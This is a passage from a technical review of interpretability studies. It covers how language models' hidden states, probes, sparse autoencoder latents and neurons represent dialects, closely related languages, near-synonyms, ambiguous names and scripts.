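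The curve also cannot show that a model has lost the distinction between the dialects. Yang also trained a linear probe on one hidden state per text, recorded at the point where the model answers a reasoning problem. The probe distinguished AAVE from standard English with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. Accuracy stayed above 86% even when Yang made the models process the input character by character, which removes differences in how the tokenizer splits dialect words.

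High similarity doesn't guarantee equal performance. On the reasoning problems, AAVE was more similar to standard English than any other alteration that preserved the meaning, but it reduced the models' accuracy the most.

### Portuguese, Spanish and other close pairs

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) studied Portuguese and Spanish, which are closely related but separate languages, in Llama 3.2 1B. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the model's hidden states over each sentence. They then averaged these sentence vectors to get a centroid for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, 98 to 99% of the sentences were closest to the centroid of their own language, and TED talks gave similar results. They take this as evidence against the common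 view that the middle layers represent concepts independently of language.

One study tested 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). It concludes that the model leans towards Spanish from layer 4 onwards, but its counts don't clearly support this. In layer 8, 77% of the sentences were closest to the Portuguese centroid and 23% to the Spanish one. In layer 16, the last, 68% were closest to the French centroid, although none of them is French.

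The comparison sentences, which followed a clearly Portuguese sentence, gave an equally odd result, with 97% of them closest to the French centroid in layer 16. This may be because the centroids came from parliamentary debates and the test sentences from news sites. If so, the last layer's clusters reflect the kind of text as well as the language, and a near-perfect score on one corpus may not carry over to another.

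Martins and Dunn's last experiment used a linear classifier on about 200 languages, some of them closely related. Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, reached F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.89 depending on the layer. Asturian, which is close to Spanish, reached 0.84 to 0.88. Portuguese scored 0.93 to 0.96.

Hindi and Urdu are nearly identical in everyday speech but are written in different scripts, so a probe trained on text could separate them by detecting the script alone. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found that a probe on the later layers could almost perfectly distinguish sentences in their native script from romanised versions of the same sentences. Speech lacks this cue, and *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Speech Encoders and Training Objectives* (2026) found that two speech models often confused Hindi and Urdu, and that one of them classified almost all the Urdu as Hindi.

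### Why whole texts separate better than single words

The 99% figure for Portuguese and Spanish and the 25% figure for Arabic dialects come from very different tasks. Martins and Dunn's task involved three languages, while Sallouh and colleagues' involved 26 varieties, some from neighbouring cities. But much of the gap probably comes from whether the task used whole sentences or single words.

Averaging over a sentence cancels some of the noise in the individual hidden states, as the worked example showed. It also combines evidence from different words, which helps because many words are the same in several dialects. The hidden state of a shared word can identify the dialect only if an earlier word has indicated it. One or two distinctive words are enough to identify a sentence's dialect, but a word-level probe has to classify all the other words too.

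Yang's probe shows that averaging isn't essential. It used a single hidden state from the end of a long text, where attention could already have combined cues from the preceding text. The Arabic data provide weak evidence of the same effect. When Sallouh and colleagues excluded the beginnings of the sentences, leaving words with more context before them, the share of likelihood ratios below 1 fell slightly in the middle layers.

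Sentences can therefore form clear clusters even when words overlap. A direct test would analyse the same sentences at both the word and sentence levels, but Sallouh and colleagues report only word-level results, and Martins and Dunn report only sentence-level ones. Averaging might help only modestly in MADAR, because its sentences are short.

### Control tasks for probes

The standard objection to probing is that the probe may learn the task on its own. A probe can usually identify a word from its hidden state, so with enough labelled examples it could learn that *riyooq* is Gulf and *tarwiqa* is Levantine. It could then score well even if the model didn't represent dialect separately from the words.

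One precaution is to keep the probe simple, which is why Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *From FusHa to Folk*, used linear classifiers to compare models of MSA and the dialects. But even a linear probe can memorise many words. Hewitt and Liang proposed a more direct check in 2019, the control task. As *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies it, each word form gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and an identical probe has to learn these labels. Because the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

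selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a dialect probe is right 25% of the time. Memorised words could explain most of its success if it scores 22% on the control task, but probably not if it scores 5%. Sallouh and colleagues compare their probe only with chance, so their result shows that the dialect can be read from the hidden states, but not how much of the probe's accuracy comes from recognising individual words.

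Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, studied a related question with a broader set of controls. They had Gemma 3 4B write 270 research article introductions in the role of a British or Chinese academic. A probe on the averaged hidden states identified the nationality with 96.8% accuracy. With shuffled labels, its accuracy was 49.9%, and a classifier that used only words and word pairs did no better than chance. When the probe was trained on texts from one family of prompts and tested on texts from another, accuracy ranged from 59% to 93%.

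Shuffled labels are a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's. Shuffling breaks any stable link between a word and a label, so even a probe that had memorised every word would score at chance on new texts. None of these controls rules out the possibility that the probe detected the nationality stated in the prompt rather than a British or Chinese way of writing. Attention could have carried the stated nationality into the hidden states of the generated words.

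A dialect probe would be more convincing if it beat a classifier based on the words alone when tested on writers and topics absent from its training data. Even then, only an intervention could show whether the model uses the information the probe detects, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge about their own probe.

### Colombian identity in natural-language readings

A probe can find only the categories that researchers have labelled in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that avoids this limit by describing hidden states in ordinary text. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state into a short explanation. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the hidden state from the explanation alone. The two models are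 trained together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

The method had an early success with inferred identity. A test version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The method's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found the likely cause in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not.

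Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues looked for a similar inference about Colombian users in *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They wrote 15 short scenarios in Spanish and English. Five had an explicit Colombian marker, five had one subtle cue and five had neither. They took hidden states from layer 20 at four points in each prompt, and a language model checked the autoencoders' explanations of those states for mentions of nationality.

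At the last of the four points, 7 of the 9 explanations for subtle-cue prompts mentioned a nationality, compared with 2 of 10 for neutral prompts (p = 0.023). But many of these mentions named the wrong country, such as Spain, Turkey or Canada. Across all four points, only 4 of the 39 explanations for subtle-cue prompts named Colombia or something unmistakably Colombian, and none of those for neutral prompts did. The significant result is therefore about mentioning any nationality, and the evidence for Colombia in particular is much weaker.

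The study also reveals little about regional Spanish, because its cues were mostly names of Colombian institutions and services, and half the prompts were in English. The verbaliser linked TransMilenio, Bogotá's bus system, with Colombia in both languages, but it linked *tutela*, a Colombian legal procedure, with Colombia only in Spanish. For an English prompt that mentioned EPS, a type of Colombian health insurer, it named the American insurers Blue Cross and Aetna. At best, the explanations show that the model connects some local names with Colombia, not that it recognises a Colombian way of writing.

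Specific claims like these are the least reliable part of the method. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audited the publicly released verbaliser for the same model and layer. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter, but the reconstruction depended much more on a text's general meaning than on its details.

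The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* trained new verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B on a smaller dataset. A language model judged 7.6% of their claims plausible, down from 21% before the reconstruction training. Another verbaliser and its reconstructor, which started out from deliberately false descriptions, rebuilt the hidden states almost as well, though almost all of the verbaliser's claims were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the explanation is true.

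The method is still improving. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims with extensions, some of which use several layers and positions at once. For a narrow question, such as whether a text is in Colombian or Peninsular Spanish, a linear probe with labelled examples is probably better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a comparison in which the explanations could be used to pick out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same hidden states.

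## Probing studies of near-synonyms and named entities

Two dialects differ in many words, spellings and endings at once, so researchers can't easily tell which differences a probe has picked up. Near-synonyms and names are simpler cases, and they pose opposite problems. The model receives "slim" and "skinny" as different tokens but has to learn how their uses differ. "Georgia" is spelled the same whether it means the country or the American state, so the model can tell the two apart only from context.

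### Recognising synonyms

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether a linear probe can identify the relation between two words. From WordNet they drew 1,000 pairs for each of four relations: synonyms (happy and joyful), antonyms (happy and sad), hypernyms, where the second word is more general (dog and animal), and hyponyms, where it is more specific (dog and beagle). Another 1,000 pairs of unrelated words formed a fifth class. They put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", and averaged the model's hidden states over each sentence. No word occurred in both the training and the test pairs, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. Its accuracy at the best layer for each class was as follows, compared with 0.20 for guessing:

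| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Larger models did better on every relation, and antonyms were the easiest for all three models. Diera and Scherp rank synonyms as the hardest, but for Llama the difference between synonyms and hypernyms is within the margin of error. Averaged over all layers, Llama scored lower on hypernyms than on synonyms (0.66 against 0.72).

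Cosine similarity separated the word pairs much less clearly than the probes did. In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the embedding layer, but the difference disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the similarities also converged until the relation between the words made almost no difference, apart from a slight gap at Llama's last layer. The worked example with two dialects also combined high cosine similarity with an accurate probe. The two measurements aren't quite comparable, though, because Diera and Scherp computed the similarities without the neutral sentences, whereas the probing experiment put both words in the same sentence, so attention could compare them.

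They then used a sparse autoencoder to try to change the probe's classifications. For Llama, they chose the 256 of 32,768 latents with the largest probe weights for a given relation. Adding the synonym latents to the hidden states of unrelated pairs raised the share labelled as synonyms by 66 percentage points. When they removed these latents from real synonym pairs, 24% of the pairs lost their correct label, compared with 62% for antonyms. Randomly chosen latents had less than a tenth of the effect. In GPT-2, even the chosen latents had little effect.

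Diera and Scherp measured all of these effects on the probe. They did not test whether the intervention changed the words the model predicts, and they do not claim that it does. Some change in the probe's output was to be expected, since they had picked the latents by their weight in the probe. The experiment shows that a small set of latents carries the information the probe uses in Llama, but it does not show that the model uses those latents to choose a word.

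Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, set a harder test, in which the two words never shared a sentence. They took nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the sense of each word, and again kept the test words out of the training data. Their probe gives each relation r the score

z = uᵀ W v

where u and v are the hidden states of the two words and W is a matrix learned for that relation. The matrix turns the first word's hidden state into a direction, and the score depends on how far the second word lies along it. To see how much the probe could achieve without any help from the model, they trained it on random vectors as well and subtracted the result.

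Under these conditions, asymmetric relations such as hypernymy were easier to detect than the symmetric ones, synonymy and antonymy. Diera and Scherp had found antonymy the easiest relation to detect. Their probe may have benefited from having both words in one sentence, but the data also differ, since Cao and colleagues used only nouns and had just 137 pairs of antonymous senses.

Synonyms don't always have the most similar hidden states. Cao and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Garcia with sentences such as "we're going to the airport by coach". If BERT, an older language model, represented synonymy through distance, "coach" should be closer to "bus" than to "bicycle" when each word fills the same place in the sentence. This was true in fewer than half of the cases for BERT, but in more than half for older static vectors, which ignore the sentence. Garcia attributed this to BERT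 relying so heavily on the surrounding words that different words in the same position have similar hidden states.

### What separates two near-synonyms

A probe can recognise two words as synonyms even if the model does not encode how they differ. For example, it could label "slim" and "skinny" as synonyms every time even if the hidden states contained nothing about which is usually a compliment. Researchers could test for such differences by training a probe to pick, for example, the more flattering word in each pair, and then trying it on new pairs.

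A test of whether a model separates the meanings of near-synonyms has to account for word form, because any two words can be told apart by form alone. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared how word form and meaning affect MLP neuron activations, using words in SemCor sentences and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Activations were more similar for one word in two unrelated senses, such as "bank" for a lender and a riverside, than for two synonyms with the same sense. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms.

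To compare layers, they divided this gap by the full range of similarity:

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Word form therefore matters less by the last layer, but even there it matters more than shared meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for the directions responsible for the gap. For each of 62 words, they subtracted its synonym's average activations from its own, then found the main directions along which these differences vary. Removing 20 of these directions, at most 1% of the dimensions, reduced the gap by 37 to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. They interpret the directions as encoding word identity. But subtracting "skinny" from "slim" leaves any difference in connotation as well as the difference in form, so some of the 20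 directions may encode nuance.

The clearest evidence that models capture nuances between near-synonyms comes from Hindi and from word2vec, a simpler kind of model. Many Hindi words of Sanskrit origin have a near-synonym of Perso-Arabic origin, and the choice between them depends on style, culture and religion. Bakowski (2026), in *The power of context*, collected 135 such pairs and trained word2vec on about 768 million tokens of Hindi. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, was then trained to predict each word's origin from its vector. Over 100,000 random splits into training and test words, it was right about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

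Word2vec learns a word's vector only from its neighbours (here five on either side), not its spelling, so the classifier must have relied on how people use the words. It also had to separate words with similar meanings, since a test word's synonym was often in the training set with the opposite label. No single dimension of the vectors was decisive, and the classifier often mislabelled about a fifth of the words.

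Bakowski's result concerns a contrast that affects many words. A writer who prefers one Sanskrit-derived word probably prefers others too, so these words tend to appear together and the classifier can learn the style they share. Formality is a similar contrast. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) defines a formality scale in another set of static vectors with pairs such as "test" and "verify", or "terrible" and "disastrous", where the second word is more formal. The difference between "slim" and "skinny" may not recur in enough other pairs for a classifier to learn it this way.

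### Different wordings of one meaning

Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, studied how hidden states in Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 4 E4B change when the wording varies but the meaning stays the same. One dataset has 1,200 sentences expressing 40 properties in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. For each property, some sentences are close translations of one another and others are free rewordings, such as "It has a very high temperature" or "You would burn yourself on it" for "The object is hot".

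In the raw hidden states, cosine similarity grouped the sentences mainly by language. Godoy Ortiz then averaged the hidden states over each sentence and removed the five directions with the most variance (eight in Pythia). After this, in 19 to 76% of layers, depending on the model, sentences about the same property were the most similar, followed by sentences about related properties, such as hot and cold, and then sentences about unrelated ones. Removing the directions also made it easier to find a sentence's counterpart in another language among 40 candidates. At the middle of the network, the success rate rose from 22.5 to 60.8% in Llama, but only from 22 to 33% in Gemma.

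A second measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how much the hidden states vary along each direction:

distance² = Σᵢ (uᵢ · (x − y))² / λᵢ

Here x and y are two hidden states, uᵢ is one of the main directions of variation, and λᵢ is the variance along it. Dividing by λᵢ gives more weight to differences along directions in which hidden states vary little. By this measure, translations were the closest pairs and free rewordings of the same property were the farthest apart, even farther than sentences about unrelated properties. In Llama, the average distance was 9.6 for translations and 17.4 for free rewordings such as "hot" and "burn yourself".

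Differences in wording, and possibly in nuance, therefore lie partly along directions with little overall variance, where they barely affect cosine similarity. Godoy Ortiz tried 92 ways of estimating the variance. Translations were closest under all of them, but the complete ordering held under only 41. Free rewordings differ in grammar and content as well as nuance. For example, saying that something would burn you isn't quite the same as saying that it is hot.

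The other dataset, with 3,840 sentences, tests what happens when a phrase becomes more specific. "Report" is expanded in four steps to "certified annual environmental audit report". In a control chain, it is expanded to "written dated formal official report", where the added words mostly describe what is typical of reports. Each step has 16 wordings. When hidden states were averaged over the sentence, the specific phrases moved farther from the starting point than the controls did in every layer of all four models. Their 16 wordings also clustered more tightly in 97 to 100% of layers.

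The average sentence grew by less than one token, so length can't explain this. The results also held when Godoy Ortiz compared only chains built on the same seven nouns. In a blind check, people agreed with the intended difference in specificity in 179 of 180 comparisons.

*Meaning Contracts* includes near-synonyms only in a stress test with four chains, one of which ends in "large big huge enormous object". Piling up near-synonyms tightened the clusters in Pythia and Qwen about as much as actually narrowing the meaning did. The effect was weaker in Llama and Gemma. Four chains are too few to be conclusive, and stacking "large" and "huge" doesn't test whether a model distinguishes them. The paper is good evidence that hidden states reflect specificity, but it does not measure connotation, register or the choice between two words.

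### One name for several entities, several names for one

Researchers have tested names more directly, because the right answer is usually clear. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, distinguish two difficulties. Ambiguity means one name can refer to several entities, such as "Oxford" for a city, a university or a town in Mississippi. Variability means one entity has several names, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" for the same team.

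They measure ambiguity with entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a name's occurrences that refer to entity i. In their data, "Ohio" means the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which gives an entropy of 0.32 bits. "Oxford" is spread more evenly over four entities and has 1.72 bits. Variability is the average share of characters that must change to turn one of an entity's names into another.

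The dataset contains about 164,500 sentences and 7,877 entities. Sakata and colleagues recorded the hidden state of each name's last token. Because the models read from left to right, they entered every sentence twice and used the name's second occurrence, so that the model had already seen the whole sentence. They then assigned every mention to the entity whose average hidden state, or centroid, was nearest. Two measures describe the resulting clusters:

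purity = mentions of the cluster's most common entity / all mentions in the cluster

inverse purity = mentions of an entity in its own cluster / all mentions of that entity

Purity falls when a cluster mixes different entities, and inverse purity falls when one entity's mentions scatter over several clusters. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean. To get one number per model, Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against ambiguity or variability and took the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. These are the results for each model's best layer, with three baselines:

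| Representation | Ambiguity | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| FastText (static vectors) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| One random vector per name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| A new random vector per mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |

All five models did much better than the static vectors on ambiguity. Four of them also did much better on variability, but GPT-2 was only slightly ahead of FastText. The ambiguity scores, unlike the variability scores, are less impressive than they look, because random vectors score 0.67 despite containing no information about entities. This is probably because an ambiguous name has only a few candidates and every mention helps to determine its own entity's centroid.

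The clustering by Sakata and colleagues also relied on labels. They first reduced the hidden states to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Their scores are therefore more comparable to a probe's than to those from the unlabelled clustering that Sallouh and colleagues used for dialects.

Llama 2 7B reached an F1 of 0.91 on the full dataset with 20 dimensions and 0.93 with all 4,096. A linear probe on the reduced hidden states scored around 0.9, with the best results about a fifth of the way through the layers. However, FastText also reached 0.85 on the full dataset, the same as GPT-2, because most names identify their entity without context.

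Two experiments connect these clusters with the model's output. In the first, Llama 2 7B completed sentences about when an organisation was founded or where its headquarters are. The model gave its most common answer 71% of the time when an organisation's names were similar, and 39% of the time when they were very different. Sakata and colleagues attribute this to confusion between the hidden states, but they grouped the organisations by how similar their names were, not by how well their hidden states separated. Unfamiliar names could cause both the inconsistent answers and the confusion between hidden states.

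The second experiment was an intervention that inserted an entity's hidden state, such as one for San Diego, in place of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?". The wrong option was the entity with the closest hidden states, such as San Francisco. With hidden states from an early layer, Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model can therefore use the information that separates similar entities, at least when prompted to. It also answered correctly more often for entities with better-separated hidden states, but the correlation was only 0.18.

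### Names that share a surname

When two people share a surname, the last token of their names can be identical, so the model must carry the first name forward from earlier tokens to tell them apart. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, examined how much of a full name the last token's hidden state contains. They fed that state back into the model with a trained vector that prompts it to write out the name.

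The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Only 9% of random three-token sequences could be recovered in the same way, so the models treat names differently from arbitrary strings. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its number of tokens.

Some failures kept the surname but changed the first name or initial, as when "Guenther Huber" became "Peter Huber" and "M. Waugh" became "J. Waugh". The scoring was strict enough to count "Yangon" as a failure for "Rangoon", although both names refer to the same city. Averaging the hidden states over all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover but made related facts, such as the country where a landmark stands, harder to recover.

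A distinction can be missing from one hidden state and still be available to the model, so a wrong first name in this test doesn't mean that the model has confused two people. When Morand and colleagues also supplied the original sentence, Phi-2 reproduced 93% of names, up from 64%. The model can retrieve "Guenther" through attention, so it doesn't need to store the whole name in the hidden state for "Huber". Tests of the model's output are needed to determine whether similar names cause factual errors.

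### Single tokens, context and layers

The layer where a distinction appears depends on whether it comes from the words themselves or from their context. "Slim" and "skinny" already have different vectors at the embedding layer, and their difference in form matters less in deeper layers. Georgia the country and Georgia the US state start out mixed together and separate in later layers. In Llama 2 7B, the ambiguity score, which rises as the two meanings separate, was 0.38 at the embedding layer, 0.81 after one further layer and 0.87 by layer 8.

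The ambiguity score stayed high, at 0.88 in the last layer, while the variability score fell from 0.82 to 0.64. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing to predict the next word interferes with identifying the entity. Models also need context to distinguish the senses of an ordinary word. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) find that attention and deeper layers help to separate these senses.

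A sentence in a dialect can contain words that behave like near-synonyms and words that behave like ambiguous names. *Riyooq*, the Gulf word for "breakfast", can identify the dialect without context, as the word "skinny" can be told apart from "slim". Egyptian and Gulf share *bkam*, so other words are needed to identify the dialect, as they are to tell whether "Georgia" means the country or the state. A probe may therefore detect the first distinction at the embedding layer but the second only after attention has brought in information from the context.

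If the model received each sentence twice, as in Sakata and colleagues' work, even an opening *bkam* would have the rest of the sentence as context in the second copy. If Sallouh and colleagues' word-level probe then separated the dialects much better, missing context would explain much of the overlap they found. If it didn't, the hidden states of shared words may carry little information about dialect even when the sentence provides it.

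## Neurons and sparse features that respond to related languages

A probe can find a distinction anywhere in a hidden state, but it doesn't show which parts of the model respond to that distinction. To find those parts, researchers measure how active each neuron or sparse autoencoder latent is on text in each language. Closely related languages activate many of the same neurons, and some units that look specific to a language respond to its script or style instead.

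### Language activation probability entropy

The most common measure is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers run text in several languages through the model and record, for each neuron, the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. They divide these shares pₖ by their total, so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the result:

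qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

A low score means that the neuron is active mainly in one or a few languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Egyptian tokens and on 2% of Levantine and Gulf tokens. The shares add up to 0.64, so the values of q are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, and the entropy is 0.28. A neuron that is equally active in all three varieties scores ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum. Here are those two invented neurons with two others:

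| Egyptian | Levantine | Gulf | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 2% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 60% | 2% | 0.77 |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 1.08 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |

The neuron in the third row is active 1.5 times as often in Egyptian as in the other two varieties. A probe could use that difference, but LAPE hardly distinguishes this neuron from one that is equally active in all three. LAPE finds specialised neurons, so it can miss a distinction that a model encodes in small differences across many unspecialised ones.

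Dividing by the total also hides how active a neuron is overall. Shares of 6%, 0.2% and 0.2% give the same score of 0.28, so researchers filter out rarely active neurons. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, keep only neurons whose activity in at least one language is above the 95th percentile. They select the 1 to 5% of these with the lowest LAPE. They then assign each selected neuron to every language in which it passes the activity threshold, so one neuron can count as specific to several languages.

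The score also depends on which languages are included. With 21 languages the maximum is 3.04, and a neuron that is equally active in two of them and silent in the rest scores only 0.69, so it looks highly specialised. If the set contains just one variety of Arabic, a neuron that responds to Arabic in general will look specific to that variety.

### Neurons that related languages share

Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, with the threshold at 1%, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons. The paper reports this as 76.3% of the Swedish set and 74.7% of the Danish set, but its table of counts lists 420 Swedish and 431 Danish neurons, which gives 69% and 67%. By either count the overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of 420 and 431 drawn from about 4,600 neurons (1% of the model's MLP neurons) would share about 40. Dutch and Afrikaans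 share 250 neurons.

Even less similar languages commonly share neurons. The neuron counts for all 21 languages add up to about 10,000, so the average selected neuron is counted for at least two languages.

About 130 of the Swedish neurons are not in the Danish set. Some of them may help the model distinguish the two languages, but the activity threshold exaggerates the difference, because a neuron just above it in Swedish and just below it in Danish counts as Swedish only.

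Indonesian and Malay, which are mutually intelligible, provide a more direct test. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, studied 18 languages and found a strong overlap between the LAPE neurons of these two. They then gave three small models factual sentences to complete in one language while amplifying the neurons of another. For each sentence they computed

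δ = log p(answer in the target language) − log p(answer in the source language)

and counted how often the amplification raised δ. An intervention that favoured neither language should raise it about half the time.

Starting from Indonesian, the researchers set the target language's neurons to their median activation in that language. For every target except Malay, this raised δ in at least 83% of sentences, and usually in all of them. For Malay, it raised δ in 53 to 56% of sentences in all three models. The likely reason is that the Malay neurons also raise the probability of Indonesian answers. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, amplifying them improved some translations into Indonesian. Identical answers can't explain the lower percentages for Malay, because the researchers had removed items such as "Jerman", which means Germany in both languages.

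The one exception was Malay in SeaLLMs, a model trained mainly on Southeast Asian languages, where the figure rose to 86% when the researchers set the neurons to their maximum instead of their median. It stayed at 48% and 57% in the other two models. More training on a region's languages may produce neurons that separate those languages better, but one model at one setting is weak evidence.

### Sparse autoencoder latents for single languages

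A neuron that two languages share may have unrelated functions in each. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are more specialised, which should reduce this problem.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, rank latents by a monolinguality score:

ν = (average activation in language L) − (average activation in the other languages)

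Each latent's score for a language was computed from 100 parallel sentences in each of ten languages, of which Spanish, Portuguese and French were the closest to one another. For most languages, one latent per layer scored far above the rest.

The score can be high for one language even when the latent responds almost as strongly to a close relative. Suppose a latent has an average activation of 10 in Spanish, 9 in Portuguese and 0 in the other eight languages. Its score for Spanish is 10 − 9/9 = 9, close to the 10 it would get if it did not activate on Portuguese. Its score for Portuguese is 7.9, so it could rank near the top for both. Subtracting the highest average among the other languages, instead of their mean, would reveal the overlap by lowering the Spanish score to 1.

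In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish. When Deng and colleagues ablated the top two latents for a language, the model generally became much worse at predicting text in that language and only slightly worse in the others. But in some layers, ablating the French latents also made the model clearly worse at predicting Spanish, while its performance on Japanese hardly changed.

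These language-specific latents respond to context as well as to individual words. The researchers took sentences that end in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish beginning, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish latents more than it did on its own, and it activated the latents of its own language less. Both effects were larger for French than for Korean. If a model had an Egyptian Arabic latent that worked the same way, distinctively Egyptian words could make it activate on a later word that Egyptian shares with Gulf Arabic. The experiment used only five sentences per language.

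*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) applies LAPE to latents instead of neurons. The 15 languages studied include two related pairs, Spanish and Portuguese, and Bulgarian and Russian. To pass, a latent must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language, and no second language can activate it at least half as often as the first. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million latents passed.

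This rule excludes shared latents, so the 540 latents can't be used to measure how much two related languages have in common. But some latents do distinguish languages well. Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of a text by counting each language's active latents, and this was almost as accurate overall as fastText, a standard language classifier. Suppressing a language's latents also mainly harmed predictions in that language.

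*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) identifies latents for a language using text in that language alone. The researchers take 100 sentences and keep the latents that are active in all of them. Many of these respond to things that any text contains, such as punctuation, so the researchers also generate sequences of random tokens and discard every latent that is active in all of those. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually leaves fewer than five latents per language.

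Wong and colleagues checked the specificity of these latents on English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, none of which are very closely related. The strongest latent for each language except English responded almost exclusively to that language, and ablating a latent harmed only its own language. But the selection method doesn't compare a language with its close relatives. If the 100 sentences were in Egyptian Arabic, a latent for Arabic in general would pass the filter, because random tokens don't resemble Levantine Arabic.

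The paper's steering experiments include closer pairs: Spanish and Portuguese, Polish and Czech, and German and Dutch. The aim was to make the model translate English into a language that the prompt didn't name. The method's score combines choosing the right language with translation quality. In Llama, it was 30.8 for German but only 2.7 for Dutch. The similarity of the two languages may not explain the low Dutch score, because Vietnamese, which has no close relative in the set, scored only 4.5, and Dutch scored 30.5 in Gemma 3 4B. These scores measure control over the output and don't show whether the Dutch latents also activate on German.

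### Script and spelling

A latent can seem specific to a language in all of these tests but actually respond to something that accompanies it. Thai, for example, has its own script, so a latent that responds to Thai letters would look like a latent for the Thai language.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated language from script by converting the same sentences into Latin letters. They selected neurons and latents with LAPE for both versions and compared the two sets A and B with the Jaccard similarity:

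J(A, B) = (units in both sets) / (units in either set)

Across the languages with non-Latin scripts, J between a language's native and Latin scripts was typically below 0.3 for both neurons and latents. It should be close to 1 if the units tracked the language itself. The romanised sentences didn't activate the English units either. Even removing the accent marks from romanised Hindi changed most of the units in the set.

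Verma and colleagues found the same low overlap in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which could translate romanised input reasonably well, so a failure to understand the romanised text probably doesn't explain the result. However, romanisation alters nearly every token, which makes it a much larger change than the difference between two dialects in one script.

Shuffling the words of each sentence had less effect. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages in Cyrillic script, J between the original and shuffled sentences was often above 0.7. Several languages in Latin script kept fewer of their latents, perhaps because they share an alphabet, so their latents must depend more on short word sequences. For most languages, the latents depend more on which words and letters occur than on word order.

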